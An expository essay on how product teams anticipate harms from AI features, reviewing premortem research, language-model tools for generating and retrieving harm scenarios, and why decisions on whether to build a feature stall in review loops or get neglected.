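A premortem can easily produce reasons for failure that concern only the company. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes one for an aviation analytics system, in which the biggest worries were getting resources, getting senior managers' approval, and persuading people to learn a new system. If the neighbourhood team imagines only that "the assistant flopped", its reasons will probably be low usage and high bills from the model provider. The leader should instead ask the team to imagine that, a year after launch,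 the company has withdrawn the assistant because it hurt people who had never used it. A moderator might then write about the private answers, and someone from customer service about complaints from people without accounts.

### What the experiments measured

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who assumed that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be wrong. Supporters of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at predicting why a plan will fail, but Collins points out that the study did not measure this. Their figure comes from a 2007 article in which Klein cited the study and wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify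 reasons for future outcomes".

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) studied overconfidence in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed, which is called a premortem, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. That is a reasonable guess for most plans, but this experiment couldn't check it because nobody carried out the plan.

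In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for handling a security breach. Imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, the effect on confidence was about the same for groups and individuals, but a study this small could easily miss a difference.

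The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams were trained in either brainstorming or the premortem. Expert judges, who didn't know which method a team had used, found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the premortem teams' work. Those teams also more often named the rare, serious problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. These results may not carry over to predicting how a chatbot will harm strangers, which is a different task from predicting how a torpedo will fail.

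It is less clear whether a premortem changes what a team does. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals working on personal tasks, so a product team may behave differently. Still, the neighbourhood team could easily fill a board with "users abused it" and "the provider changed the model". The leader can prevent this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the team controlled.

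### Vivid stories and probability

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even when it has to be less likely. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. Another group gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing such a flood, although every such flood would also be a flood in North America. The former husband's story is persuasive for the same reason, and the neighbourhood team may design the whole product around him after hearing it.

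CIDRAP's *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario* observes that people struggle to think of a risk as both horrific and unlikely, because the first suggests taking precautions and the second suggests not worrying, so they tend to pick one.

But leaving a danger out of the discussion distorts judgement too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a diagram of possible causes of a problem. When the researchers removed six of the twelve listed causes, the managers should have moved all the probability of those six to "all other", but they moved very little of it. People will probably estimate the probability of a harm that nobody describes as close to zero. If the harm is serious, that is a worse error than a somewhat inflated estimate.

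The team can use the scenario to find a harm and a design choice, then separately estimate how often that kind of harm happens, starting from the board's moderation records and advice from a domestic abuse charity. It should rate the likelihood of a harm described in a plain sentence, such as "someone uses the assistant to locate a person who is hiding", because each extra detail makes an event less probable.

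The number of reasons people are asked to list also matters. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure around the time of an exam. Three ways to fail come to mind easily, which makes failure seem likely, but the difficulty of finding twelve can make it seem unlikely. A facilitator who asks everyone for twelve ways a project could fail may therefore make the team more confident. Klein's exercise avoids this by giving people three minutes and no quota.

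### Villains and ordinary harms

Security engineers learn to look for enemies, and deliberate attacks make more compelling stories than slow decline. A team that borrows their methods may spend an hour on stalkers and never consider the carer at number 31, though mistakes like the one about the carer could be much more common. The team can correct for this by requiring a scenario with a well-meaning user for each one with a hostile user.

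Some failures happen even when people use a feature in ordinary ways. *AI Mismatches* (2025) examines concepts that need better performance than a model can realistically achieve with the available data, which makes them harmful before anyone writes code. If summaries about people must almost never be wrong, and the board is full of jokes, sarcasm and old quarrels, the assistant may be such a concept. To find out, the team has to compare the accuracy the feature needs with the accuracy it could achieve, and listing possible attackers won't help them estimate either.

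A premortem suits cumulative harms better than a misuse scenario does, because these harms have no single actor. The leader can announce that two years have passed and residents no longer answer one another, then ask what happened.

### Scenarios that change nothing

Teams can write scenarios indefinitely, so the sixth part of a scenario is there to limit them. If nobody can name a choice that would change the outcome, the team should put the scenario aside, unless it is bad enough to count against building the feature at all. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) takes a similar approach in its checklist, where teams record the malicious uses they anticipate along with what they have done to prevent them.

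Teams don't always adopt the remedies they name. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*). On average, each team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs. They seem to have found it easier to add a precaution than to give up part of the idea. The neighbourhood team might likewise add a warning label and leave the line about "people" in the concept.

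Preventing misuse sometimes depends on decisions made outside the development team. In Brubaker, Fiesler and colleagues' *Generative AI Going Awry* (2024), John Tang of Microsoft Research describes two workshops on "Dittos", AI agents that look and sound like a person and attend meetings in their place. The workshops took place while the concept was still taking shape. In one scenario, an employee broke a limit of one Ditto per person, sent many of them to meetings and gained great power from what they learned. The team realised that safe use would depend partly on the policies of the companies that bought the product. Tang reports that the workshops helped shape the design but doesn't say what changed.

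Imagining failures can also weaken a good plan. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend premortems for national security strategy but warn that participants may water a plan down or prolong the process "in a futile effort to minimize all risk". One remedy is to also imagine how doing nothing could fail. According to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein now teaches a "Double-Barreled" version that balances risk against inaction. For the neighbourhood assistant, the second announcement would be that the company dropped the idea and came to regret it. Participants might write that newcomers kept missing flood warnings buried in long threads, or that residents began pasting those threads into a general-purpose chatbot with no rule about private addresses.

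## Language models as a source of harm scenarios

A language model can write a dozen misuse scenarios in a minute, which might take a team an afternoon. Researchers have built several tools that use models for this, and they work in two ways. In generation, a model reads a description of a feature and lists harms it could lead to. In retrieval, software searches a collection of past incidents for ones involving similar features.

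A sceptical colleague can't easily dismiss a retrieved incident, because it really happened. But retrieval can only find harms that somebody reported. A language model can suggest harms that have no precedent, which helps with features that nobody has offered before. These suggestions are guesses until someone checks them, because a model writes about implausible harms as fluently as plausible ones. Asked about the neighbourhood assistant, it would describe counterfeit bin stickers as fluently as misuse by a burglar or a jealous former partner.

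### Generating harms from a description

One of the first such tools, *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), starts from a grid. The rows are the people an AI system could affect, as listed by a language model, and the columns are ways the system could go wrong, such as flagging someone wrongly or missing someone it should have flagged. For each cell, the software writes a vignette, a very short story without an ending. In a hiring example, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system wrongly judged unqualified, and the text stops at "you may be harmed because". A person or a model then completes the sentence.

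In a grid for the neighbourhood assistant, one row could be the woman who runs the corner shop and one column could be "states something false". In the vignette, the assistant would falsely tell residents that her shop had failed a hygiene inspection. The team would need to choose its columns carefully, because the researchers designed theirs for the mistakes of systems that give yes-or-no answers. The assistant can also hurt people with a correct answer, for example about an ambulance, so the grid would need another column for "reveals something true".

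The researchers tried the method on five imaginary systems, which screened job applicants, assessed loans, moderated online posts, monitored employees' messages and diagnosed disease. Ninety-eight crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, completed the vignettes and produced 4,113 answers. The researchers judged only 7% of the answers meaningless, and crowd workers had written nearly two thirds of these. The researchers had already rejected about 40% of the crowd workers' answers as spam or careless work and replaced them.

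An answer counted as meaningful if it made sense, described a harm and fitted the scenario. The researchers did not ask whether the harm was likely or serious, so the 93% is weak evidence of how useful the answers would be to a product team. The columns affected which harms people and the model described. In the moderation scenario, answers about failing to catch a toxic post more often described demeaning a group, while answers about wrongly accusing someone more often described lost money and opportunities.

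People and the model together found more kinds of harm than either did alone. For the message-monitoring system, each found about 14 kinds per affected group, and the two combined found 19. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a reason to use both. But the combined set had twice as many answers, and asking either source twice would probably have produced some new kinds too.

#### A tree of uses, people and harms

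*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works inside the software where people write prompts. When someone tries out a prompt, Farsight shows news reports about similar AI systems, along with some possible uses and harms. The user can also open a tree diagram that starts with a summary of the feature and branches into possible uses, then the people each use could affect, then the harms to those people. A language model fills in each level, and the user can edit, delete or add entries.

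For the neighbourhood assistant, one branch might start with a landlord checking a prospective tenant, move to the tenant as the person affected, and end with the tenant being rejected over an old quarrel. Someone who started from the assistant's technical faults would probably not think of the landlord.

The researchers tested Farsight on 42 Google employees with experience writing prompts. Fourteen used the full tool, 14 used a lighter version without the tree, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with the classification by Shelby and colleagues. Without help, everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser. They then used their tool or guide on a system for detecting toxic text, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

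On that last task, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than on the first, those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. In a separate comparison, 28 of the participants used both a version of Farsight and the guide, and had about four more harms with Farsight. That count included harms that the model wrote and the participant merely accepted. The gains on the unaided task are more impressive because participants had to think of those harms themselves, though only minutes after using the tool and for a very similar feature.

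Wang and colleagues found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were, and concluded that quality held steady as the number of harms rose. The ratings can't really support that conclusion. The seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality.

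At first, most participants began by considering technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them began with who would use the feature and for what. The full version of Farsight had the largest effect on how many participants considered people who don't use the feature. But participants disagreed about whether harms to these people should count. When the tool suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some thought this was crucial, while others objected to blaming a feature for harm to people who weren't using it.

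### Retrieving past incidents

Farsight finds news reports by comparing the wording of a prompt with more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Participants rated this part of the tool lower than the rest, and some complained that the reports had little to do with their prompts. The tool bases its warning symbol on how many similar reports it finds, so an AI feature that could do harm in an entirely new way would get the mildest one.

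Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built BLIP, a catalogue that people browse by subject. Software collects articles from technology magazines, and a language model picks out those that describe undesirable consequences, summarises them and sorts them under headings such as health, politics and equality. In a check of 50 summaries, 42 were accurate. The headings were accurate only 38% of the time, partly because many articles fit under more than one.

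In a test of BLIP, nine computer science researchers listed the harms of their own field (social media, voice assistants or virtual reality). They listed an average of 6.11 harms from memory, another 3.88 after searching the web, and another 7.00 with BLIP. Everyone worked in that order and moved on when they ran out of ideas. This made it harder to find new harms with BLIP, since participants had already listed the obvious ones. But they spent the most time with BLIP, and noting down a harm from a catalogue takes less foresight than thinking of one.

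The researchers had been stuck on familiar subjects. One who studied mental health on social media kept listing mental health problems, even when searching the web, and moved on to privacy and the economy only after opening the catalogue. A web search doesn't help people find unfamiliar harms much because they have to know what to search for.

In a second study, six doctoral students looked for consequences relevant to their own projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. One realised that a planned personalisation feature might have drawbacks the team hadn't discussed. Three said they would use BLIP in future and three were neutral. Some of the students thought that considering social consequences was not their job, and a better catalogue won't change that view.

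#### Which incidents carry over

A past incident can resemble a new product in its wording and still teach the team nothing. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tries to rank incidents by how well their lessons carry over to a new product. Its collection has 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. A language model, GPT-4o, sorts every product and incident into categories on eight characteristics, including the type of technology, the industry, the users and the kind of output. The software then calculates a score:

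score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident fall into the same category on that characteristic and 0 if they don't. The similarity of the two descriptions is s, and each β is a weight that the software learns from examples. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In the trained system, a match on the type of technology counted most, followed by a match on industry.

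For an email marketing product, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. For the same product, a system that compared only wording returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. GPT-4o compared 246 such pairs of recommendations and chose the one from RiskLens in 86.2% of them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 examples used to set the software's weights. RiskLens may mostly have learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. As a partial check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. After 21 people had tried the system, the researchers added 13 characteristics users had requested, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the preference rate rose to 91.4%. But they also told GPT-4o to consider similar concerns when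 judging, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

The 21 users rated their plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no comparison group, and people may well prefer a second draft whatever they did in between. One user described the earlier judgements as "just like a gut feeling" and found it easier to defend a rating with a real case. Others pointed out why a case might not apply, such as a company already having people's consent or a country having different privacy laws.

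Grok's image editing would be a good test of such a system for the neighbourhood company. Both products use material about people who never agreed to its use, and both are open to anyone with an account, so a person who knew the Grok case could see the connection immediately. Matching by wording or by RiskLens's original eight characteristics would probably rank the case low, because descriptions of the two products share almost no vocabulary, and one makes pictures while the other answers questions in text.

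Retrieval is also poor at finding slow harms, because magazines report leaks, lawsuits and scandals, and few would run a story about residents who gradually stopped answering one another. Pang and colleagues warn that their sources are in English and written for readers who follow technology, so they may miss harms to other people.

### Ten workshops with and without AI

Most of these tools help one person working alone, but a harm session is a meeting. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested AI help with teams in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They first held five workshops with 28 people to design the tool. Two groups brainstormed without AI about a companion chatbot for emotional support, then described the help they would have liked. The other three groups tried an early version of the tool on a shared online whiteboard, where it added its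 own idea every few minutes.

People found the interruptions intrusive, and one called them "patronising". The researchers changed the tool so that it mostly waited for a request. A team could ask it for a hint a few words long; a complete risk, benefit or mitigation; a grouping of similar notes; or real incidents related to the discussion.

Another 54 people then took part in ten evaluation workshops, in teams of four to seven. Six teams discussed the companion chatbot. Two used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two brainstormed freely. One team in each pair had the AI tool. The other four teams discussed a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. They used either the Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping, again with and without the tool.

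Each team listed benefits and risks, then proposed mitigations for the risks. The researchers recruited 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering, and five of them who had not attended the workshops rated each item.

| System | Items | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| | Risks | 96 | 80 |
| | Mitigations | 78 | 54 |
| | Total | 242 | 163 |
| Kidney system | Benefits | 33 | 27 |
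| | Risks | 46 | 42 |
| | Mitigations | 59 | 29 |
| | Total | 138 | 98 |

The chatbot teams with AI produced 48% more items in total, but only 20% more risks. Benefits increased the most, more than doubling. For the kidney system, risks rose by about 10% while mitigations doubled. A team that mainly wants help finding harms should therefore expect a smaller gain than the overall increase. The paper's text reports a 22% overall increase for the kidney system, but the counts in its table show 41%. The 22% matches the increase in benefits alone.

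Raters also gave the assisted chatbot teams higher scores on most measures. The plausibility of their risks averaged 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for teams without AI, and the severity averaged 3.56, compared with 3.30. The difference was larger for the plausibility of mitigations, which scored 3.94 with the tool and 3.31 without it. The tool made no clear difference to creativity. The two groups' risks scored almost the same for how unusual they were and how specific they were to this chatbot, though the assisted teams' benefits seemed slightly more novel.

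For the kidney system, the risks the assisted teams identified were more specific to the product, and their mitigations looked somewhat more effective. Most other scores barely differed. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI builds on the expertise people already have, so it helps less with a specialised subject. Nobody in the two assisted kidney teams worked in health, which fits that explanation but also means the study can't show how much the tool would help a transplant surgeon.

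#### Who thought of the long-term harms

The researchers noticed that risks written by people were more often systemic and long-term, while those written by the AI mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. They don't report a count. If the pattern is real, a team that relied on the tool would tend to miss slow changes to a neighbourhood, which are already the hardest external consequences to foresee.

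The tool's instructions may explain part of the pattern. They required one "specific, actionable" risk in fewer than ten words, written as a verb and an object. "Misidentifies residents with the same surname" fits that format much more easily than a chain of effects in which residents stop answering one another, newcomers then have nobody to ask, and after two years the assistant has nothing left to summarise. A different prompt might produce different risks, and a team can ask for effects that would take five years to appear.

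#### Structured methods against free-form brainstorming

The researchers dropped free-form brainstorming from the kidney workshops because, they say, the structured methods had clearly done better in the chatbot workshops. Their ratings support this for Empathy Mapping but not for the Futures Wheel. Chatbot risks from Empathy Mapping scored 4.03 for plausibility, compared with 3.72 for free-form brainstorming, and also scored higher for severity and novelty. Risks from the first ring of the Futures Wheel scored 3.69 for plausibility, about the same as free-form brainstorming. The score fell to 3.55 in the second ring and 3.32 in the third, as expected, since the outer rings are the most speculative.

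For the kidney system, the order of the two methods reversed, with risks in the first ring of the Futures Wheel scoring 3.95 for severity and those from Empathy Mapping scoring 3.30. Imagining one person's feelings may suit a companion chatbot better than a system for allocating organs, or the teams may have differed. The chatbot comparison also covers more items than the evaluation workshops produced, probably because it includes the earlier design workshops, when the tool worked differently.

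### How much the workshops can show

Only one team worked under each combination of product, method and AI help. If the Empathy Mapping team with AI did well, nobody can tell whether the tool helped or those four people would have done well without it. Comparing all the assisted chatbot teams with all the unassisted ones is better, but there were only three of each.

Six teams can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the tool did nothing, all three assisted teams would still have a one-in-20 chance of coming out on top. With two kidney teams on each side, the chance would be one in six. The paper reports much stronger statistical evidence because it analyses the ratings of individual items, but items from the same meeting come from the same people and aren't independent. The teams also differed in background. In the assisted chatbot teams, 12 of the 15 people came from computing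 or AI, compared with nine of the 14 in the unassisted ones.

Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the AI. If that share held for the teams using the chatbot, their members wrote at least 180 of the 242 items themselves, more than the 163 from the teams without AI. The tool may have prompted people to think of more ideas, or the teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with.

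The tool ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and the workshops took place that summer. Today's models are much more capable, so the small gains for the kidney system may already be out of date. The older studies used even weaker models. Better models probably make fewer nonsensical suggestions, but someone who can recognise which suggestions matter is still needed.

Afterwards, the chatbot teams with AI also reported less anxiety about being responsible for the chatbot (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more willingness to use it or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97, also on a five-point scale). The researchers count this as an improvement, but it could be a problem, because a long list of mitigations can reassure people before anyone has built any of them. As with the drop in confidence after a premortem, the researchers didn't check whether the change was justified.

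### Whether a longer list helps

These studies mostly count harms and treat a higher count as better, which makes sense when a team is short of ideas. A team using a language model has enough ideas but still has to judge them. Nine responsible-AI professionals who reviewed the output of AHA! said they found harms they wouldn't have thought of, but also that the tool could replace the problem of thinking up harms with the demanding one of reviewing them.

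AHA! produced about 820 answers for each system. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than two hours, before any discussion. When the researchers sorted all 4,113 answers by type of harm, they needed only a little over 50 types. Much of a long list is repetition, so a team should group similar entries before discussing them. Teams also found grouping the most useful part of the workshop tool.

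All nine researchers in the first BLIP study stopped before their time was up because they had no more ideas, but a language model can always produce more harm scenarios. Someone who wants to avoid a decision can keep asking for ten more, and each will sound plausible enough to deserve discussion. Someone who wants to look thorough can attach 200 risks to an impact assessment, which makes the five that matter hard to find.

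After seeing more possible harms, one participant in the Farsight study said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building. None of these studies followed a team long enough to learn whether such doubts changed a product, or whether longer lists slowed decisions. Until one does, the neighbourhood team could apply the same limit as for misuse scenarios and set aside any group of harms that wouldn't affect a decision about the assistant.

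### When to bring the model in

Teams in the workshops mostly turned to the AI when they were stuck or running out of time. Using it late is risky because tired people who are short of time are likely to accept the AI's suggestions. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", but the study did not measure how often teams accepted bad suggestions.

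If a team starts with a language model and the first suggestions concern privacy, the conversation may stay on privacy, just as a group can get stuck on the first speaker's topic. Several participants wanted to come up with their own ideas first, and one worried that the AI's suggestions would replace ideas the team might otherwise have had. The professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a second check.

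Govers and colleagues recommend little AI help at first and more later. This is reasonable advice, but it is based on what people preferred and when they chose to use the tool. The researchers didn't assign some teams to use AI early and others late, so they can't say which produces a better list. The Farsight results suggest that teams could instead practise with the tool on a different feature before the session. People who did that later listed more harms without help, and their suggestions for the real feature were their own.

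For the neighbourhood assistant, the facilitator could use the model about halfway through the session, after everyone has written notes in silence and the group has sorted them. That leaves enough time to challenge its output. Asking it for people the team has missed is probably most useful at that point, since the team can work out the harms itself. Its answer might include foster families, whose address a child's birth parents may not be allowed to know. A moderator who has read the board for years could say whether residents ever mention such families in their posts.

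The team should mark the model's suggestions, as the workshop tool did, and keep each one only if someone present can explain how the harm would happen. It should be just as careful when the model produces no new harms. That result applies only to the one prompt, but a tired team could easily take it as a reason to stop looking.

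## Why the question of whether to build goes round in circles

A team can hold a harm session, write scenarios and sort through a language model's suggestions without deciding anything. Suppose that in March the product manager asks whether the company should build the neighbourhood assistant. The privacy lawyer brings up the couple at number 14, the product manager brings up the newcomers, and everyone agrees to think about it more. In April and May, they make the same points again. Nobody has run a test, suggested a different version or decided whether to build it.

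The team is in a review loop, meaning it keeps debating whether to build without new evidence, a new option or a decision. Many slow reviews are not loops. If the team spends April testing a prototype with questions a burglar might ask, the delay is useful because the team will learn something new. Drafting a version that covers only streets and events is also progress, even if the team still can't agree, because it gives the team a new option.

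In a queue, the proposal sits in the lawyer's inbox behind eleven others and nobody is debating it. The company needs more lawyers or fewer proposals. From outside, a queue looks much like a loop, because both produce months without a launch. Neglect means that nobody asks about harm, or that somebody does and the company launches the feature without dealing with the answer. Neglect doesn't delay the launch, but it can feel like a loop to the person who raised a concern, because nobody acts on the concern in either case.

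### What keeps the debate going

"Should we build the neighbourhood assistant?" is a bad question because it allows only two answers. Supporters and opponents end up arguing over the whole assistant, even when the opponents fear only one part of it. Nobody has proposed an assistant that never answers questions about private individuals, though most people on both sides might accept one.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them described a dispute of this kind. An ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict some sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as a selling point. It eventually accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system and left the disputed function unchanged. Treating parts of the product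 separately ended the argument, but the original risk remained. Other interviewees had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over several releases.

A debate can also continue because nobody has the authority to end it. If the product manager thinks the lawyer has to approve the assistant, and the lawyer thinks lawyers only give advice, each will wait for the other to decide. Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as providing analysis and thought that product managers should make the trade-offs. That arrangement works if the product managers know about it. One interviewee said that a single lawyer could settle a matter, whatever the executives thought, by saying that regulation required something.

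A company can lose its decision owner halfway through making the decision. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One had interned on a team that had three bosses in three months, and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. A new manager who inherits the neighbourhood assistant with no record of the March meeting will reasonably ask to hold it again.

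More evidence doesn't help if nobody has said what result would be good enough. One of the people interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended software that checks how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard. The neighbourhood team would have the same trouble if its prototype revealed a private address in response to two of 50 trial questions. The lawyer would call this proof of danger, the product manager would point to the other 48, and another test wouldn't settle the disagreement.

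When nobody can meet the standard of proof, the outcome depends on what the company does by default. The intern's job was to look for proof that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down. The intern never saw any, and compared finding it to "predicting the future". The company carried on as before, so the possible harm was neglected. Under the same standard, a company that waits until everyone is satisfied would keep debating whether to build.

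A list of harms can always grow, and a longer list makes a project easier to stop even though the project is no more dangerous than before. Suppose each entry independently has a 5% chance of worrying somebody enough to hold up the assistant. The chance that at least one entry does so is 30% with the seven entries from the team's first session, 87% with 40 entries, and almost 100% with 200 entries from a language model.

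Some disagreements sound factual but are about values. The product manager says that hardly anyone on the board is hiding from a violent former partner, and the lawyer says that there are more than people think. They ask a domestic abuse charity, which estimates one resident in 2,000. Neither changes position, because they disagree about whether convenience for thousands of people can justify danger to someone who never agreed to it, and no estimate can settle that. The team could have found this out sooner by asking each of them what number would change their mind.

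People often have good reasons to disguise a moral objection. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues, "I very rarely say 'fairness' or 'ethics'", and instead offered to help product teams make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found others doing the same, some deliberately, to avoid an argument about values. This often gets problems fixed. But if the lawyer objects to the assistant on principle and says only that bad answers will annoy users, the lawyer has to find another objection when a trial shows that users are happy. The product manager then starts to suspect that no evidence would be enough.

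Fear of blame can also delay a decision. If a man uses the assistant to find his former wife, the reviewer's name is on the approval. Newcomers who miss a flood warning are unlikely to blame a reviewer who refused the assistant, because they will never know it might have told them. Refusing still annoys the product manager and perhaps the chief executive, whereas asking for another month of study annoys people only slightly. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would keep asking for more study as long as that was safer than approving or refusing.

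In many companies, though, the people who object run the greater risk. People interviewed by Ali and colleagues described workplaces that based promotions on launches and business metrics. One said that calling loudly for "more brakes" was risky. Another left a company partly because, if a problem appeared close to a launch, the job would have meant becoming a whistleblower without protection. Many said that people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face such pressure. Where objecting is this risky, people tend to approve or keep quiet, so the question of whether to build doesn't go round in circles.

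### How approvals compound

Adding reviewers can slow a decision even if each one is easy to satisfy. If seven bodies must approve a proposal, and each independently has an 80% chance of approving it on first review, the chance that all seven approve is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. For the combined chance to reach 80%, each body would need about a 97% chance of approving.

A body that doesn't approve at first usually asks for changes, so the delay also depends on who has to review the changed version. The table assumes that all the bodies review in parallel and that each has an 80% chance of approving at every review.

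| Bodies | All approve first time | Average rounds if everyone reviews again | Average rounds if only the objectors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 51% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 21% | 4.8 | 2.1 |

With monthly meetings, getting approval from seven bodies would take about five months if every change reopened every approval, but about two if approvals stayed in force. The real figures could be better or worse. Proposals usually improve with revision, and reviewers who read the same document tend to object to the same things. If all seven bodies always agreed, the chance of approval at the first attempt would be 80%, the same as with one body.

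Reviewers can want incompatible things. The neighbourhood company's privacy staff might want to delete residents' questions immediately, while its safety staff want to keep them for a year to help them spot a stalker. Each change that satisfies one group brings back the other's objection, so the proposal can go back and forth indefinitely even when both groups are reasonable and answer promptly.

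Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription*, an opinion piece from January 2026, argues that companies are creating this problem for themselves. It criticises a white paper on AI governance from a consultancy it doesn't name. The white paper recommends at least seven oversight structures:

- a generative AI governance committee
- an ethics committee or advisory board
- technology assessment processes
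- post-implementation review bodies
- a reputation response team
- oversight of innovation labs
- various cross-functional teams for specific controls

The piece calls the result a "veto chain", in which any single objection stops progress and "no single entity possesses the authority or incentive to say 'yes.'" It also notes that committees that meet monthly or quarterly can add months to even a modest project. That wait would occur even if nobody objected.

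Probably fewer than seven of the structures could veto a project, since the post-implementation reviewers and the reputation team, judging by their names, would do most of their work after a launch. If only the other five could block a project, the chance of approval at the first attempt rises from 21% to 33%. The piece assumes that all seven could, and it gives no example of a company that followed the advice and got stuck. It accepts that deliberate friction may suit an organisation in healthcare or finance.

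It also argues that when many committees share responsibility, each may assume that another has looked carefully, so all of them approve without much thought. That is plausible, but it would speed up approvals rather than stall them. The same arrangement of seven committees could therefore stop a harmless feature in one company and approve a dangerous one in another, depending on whether their members worry more about being blamed or about being a nuisance.

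### Neglect is better documented

Research on technology companies contains far more evidence of neglect than of endless debate. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines that leave time for only a superficial check. Start-ups have even more trouble finding time for the work than large companies do.

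In the earlier interviews by Ali and colleagues, product teams were usually friendly towards ethics workers but said they had to get to launch. Many consulted them only after training a model, when little could change. A director at one large company had never consulted its fairness team and said that small teams couldn't audit every product. The director also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", though academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't carry out.

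Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews between February and July 2023, as companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products. They found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist, helping with a major launch at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Some interviewees said that when problems with a generative AI product dominated the news after its release, the company had already known about them and chosen not to fix them first.

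Some of these companies did require several approvals. One interviewee's employer had added a responsible-AI review to its existing privacy, accessibility and security reviews. If each of the four had an 80% chance of approving a product as submitted, only 41% of products would pass them all without changes. But the interviewee described the new review as just another part of a release, not something that stopped releases. Product managers generally made the final decision, so the arguments did end, usually in favour of launching.

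This evidence is biased because most of it comes from people whose job is to raise concerns, and they are well placed to notice when others ignore them. Someone whose feature spent a year in committee would give a different account, but only four of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked outside responsible AI. Deng and colleagues ask researchers to study more product managers, lawyers and executives. They also note that most of the 161 studies don't focus on generative AI, and nearly all come from Western countries.

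The figure of 120 studies counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't show that companies neglect three quarters of their features. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three used workplace observation and two used controlled experiments. Interviews are good for finding out that something happens and why, but they don't reliably measure how often it happens or how long it takes.

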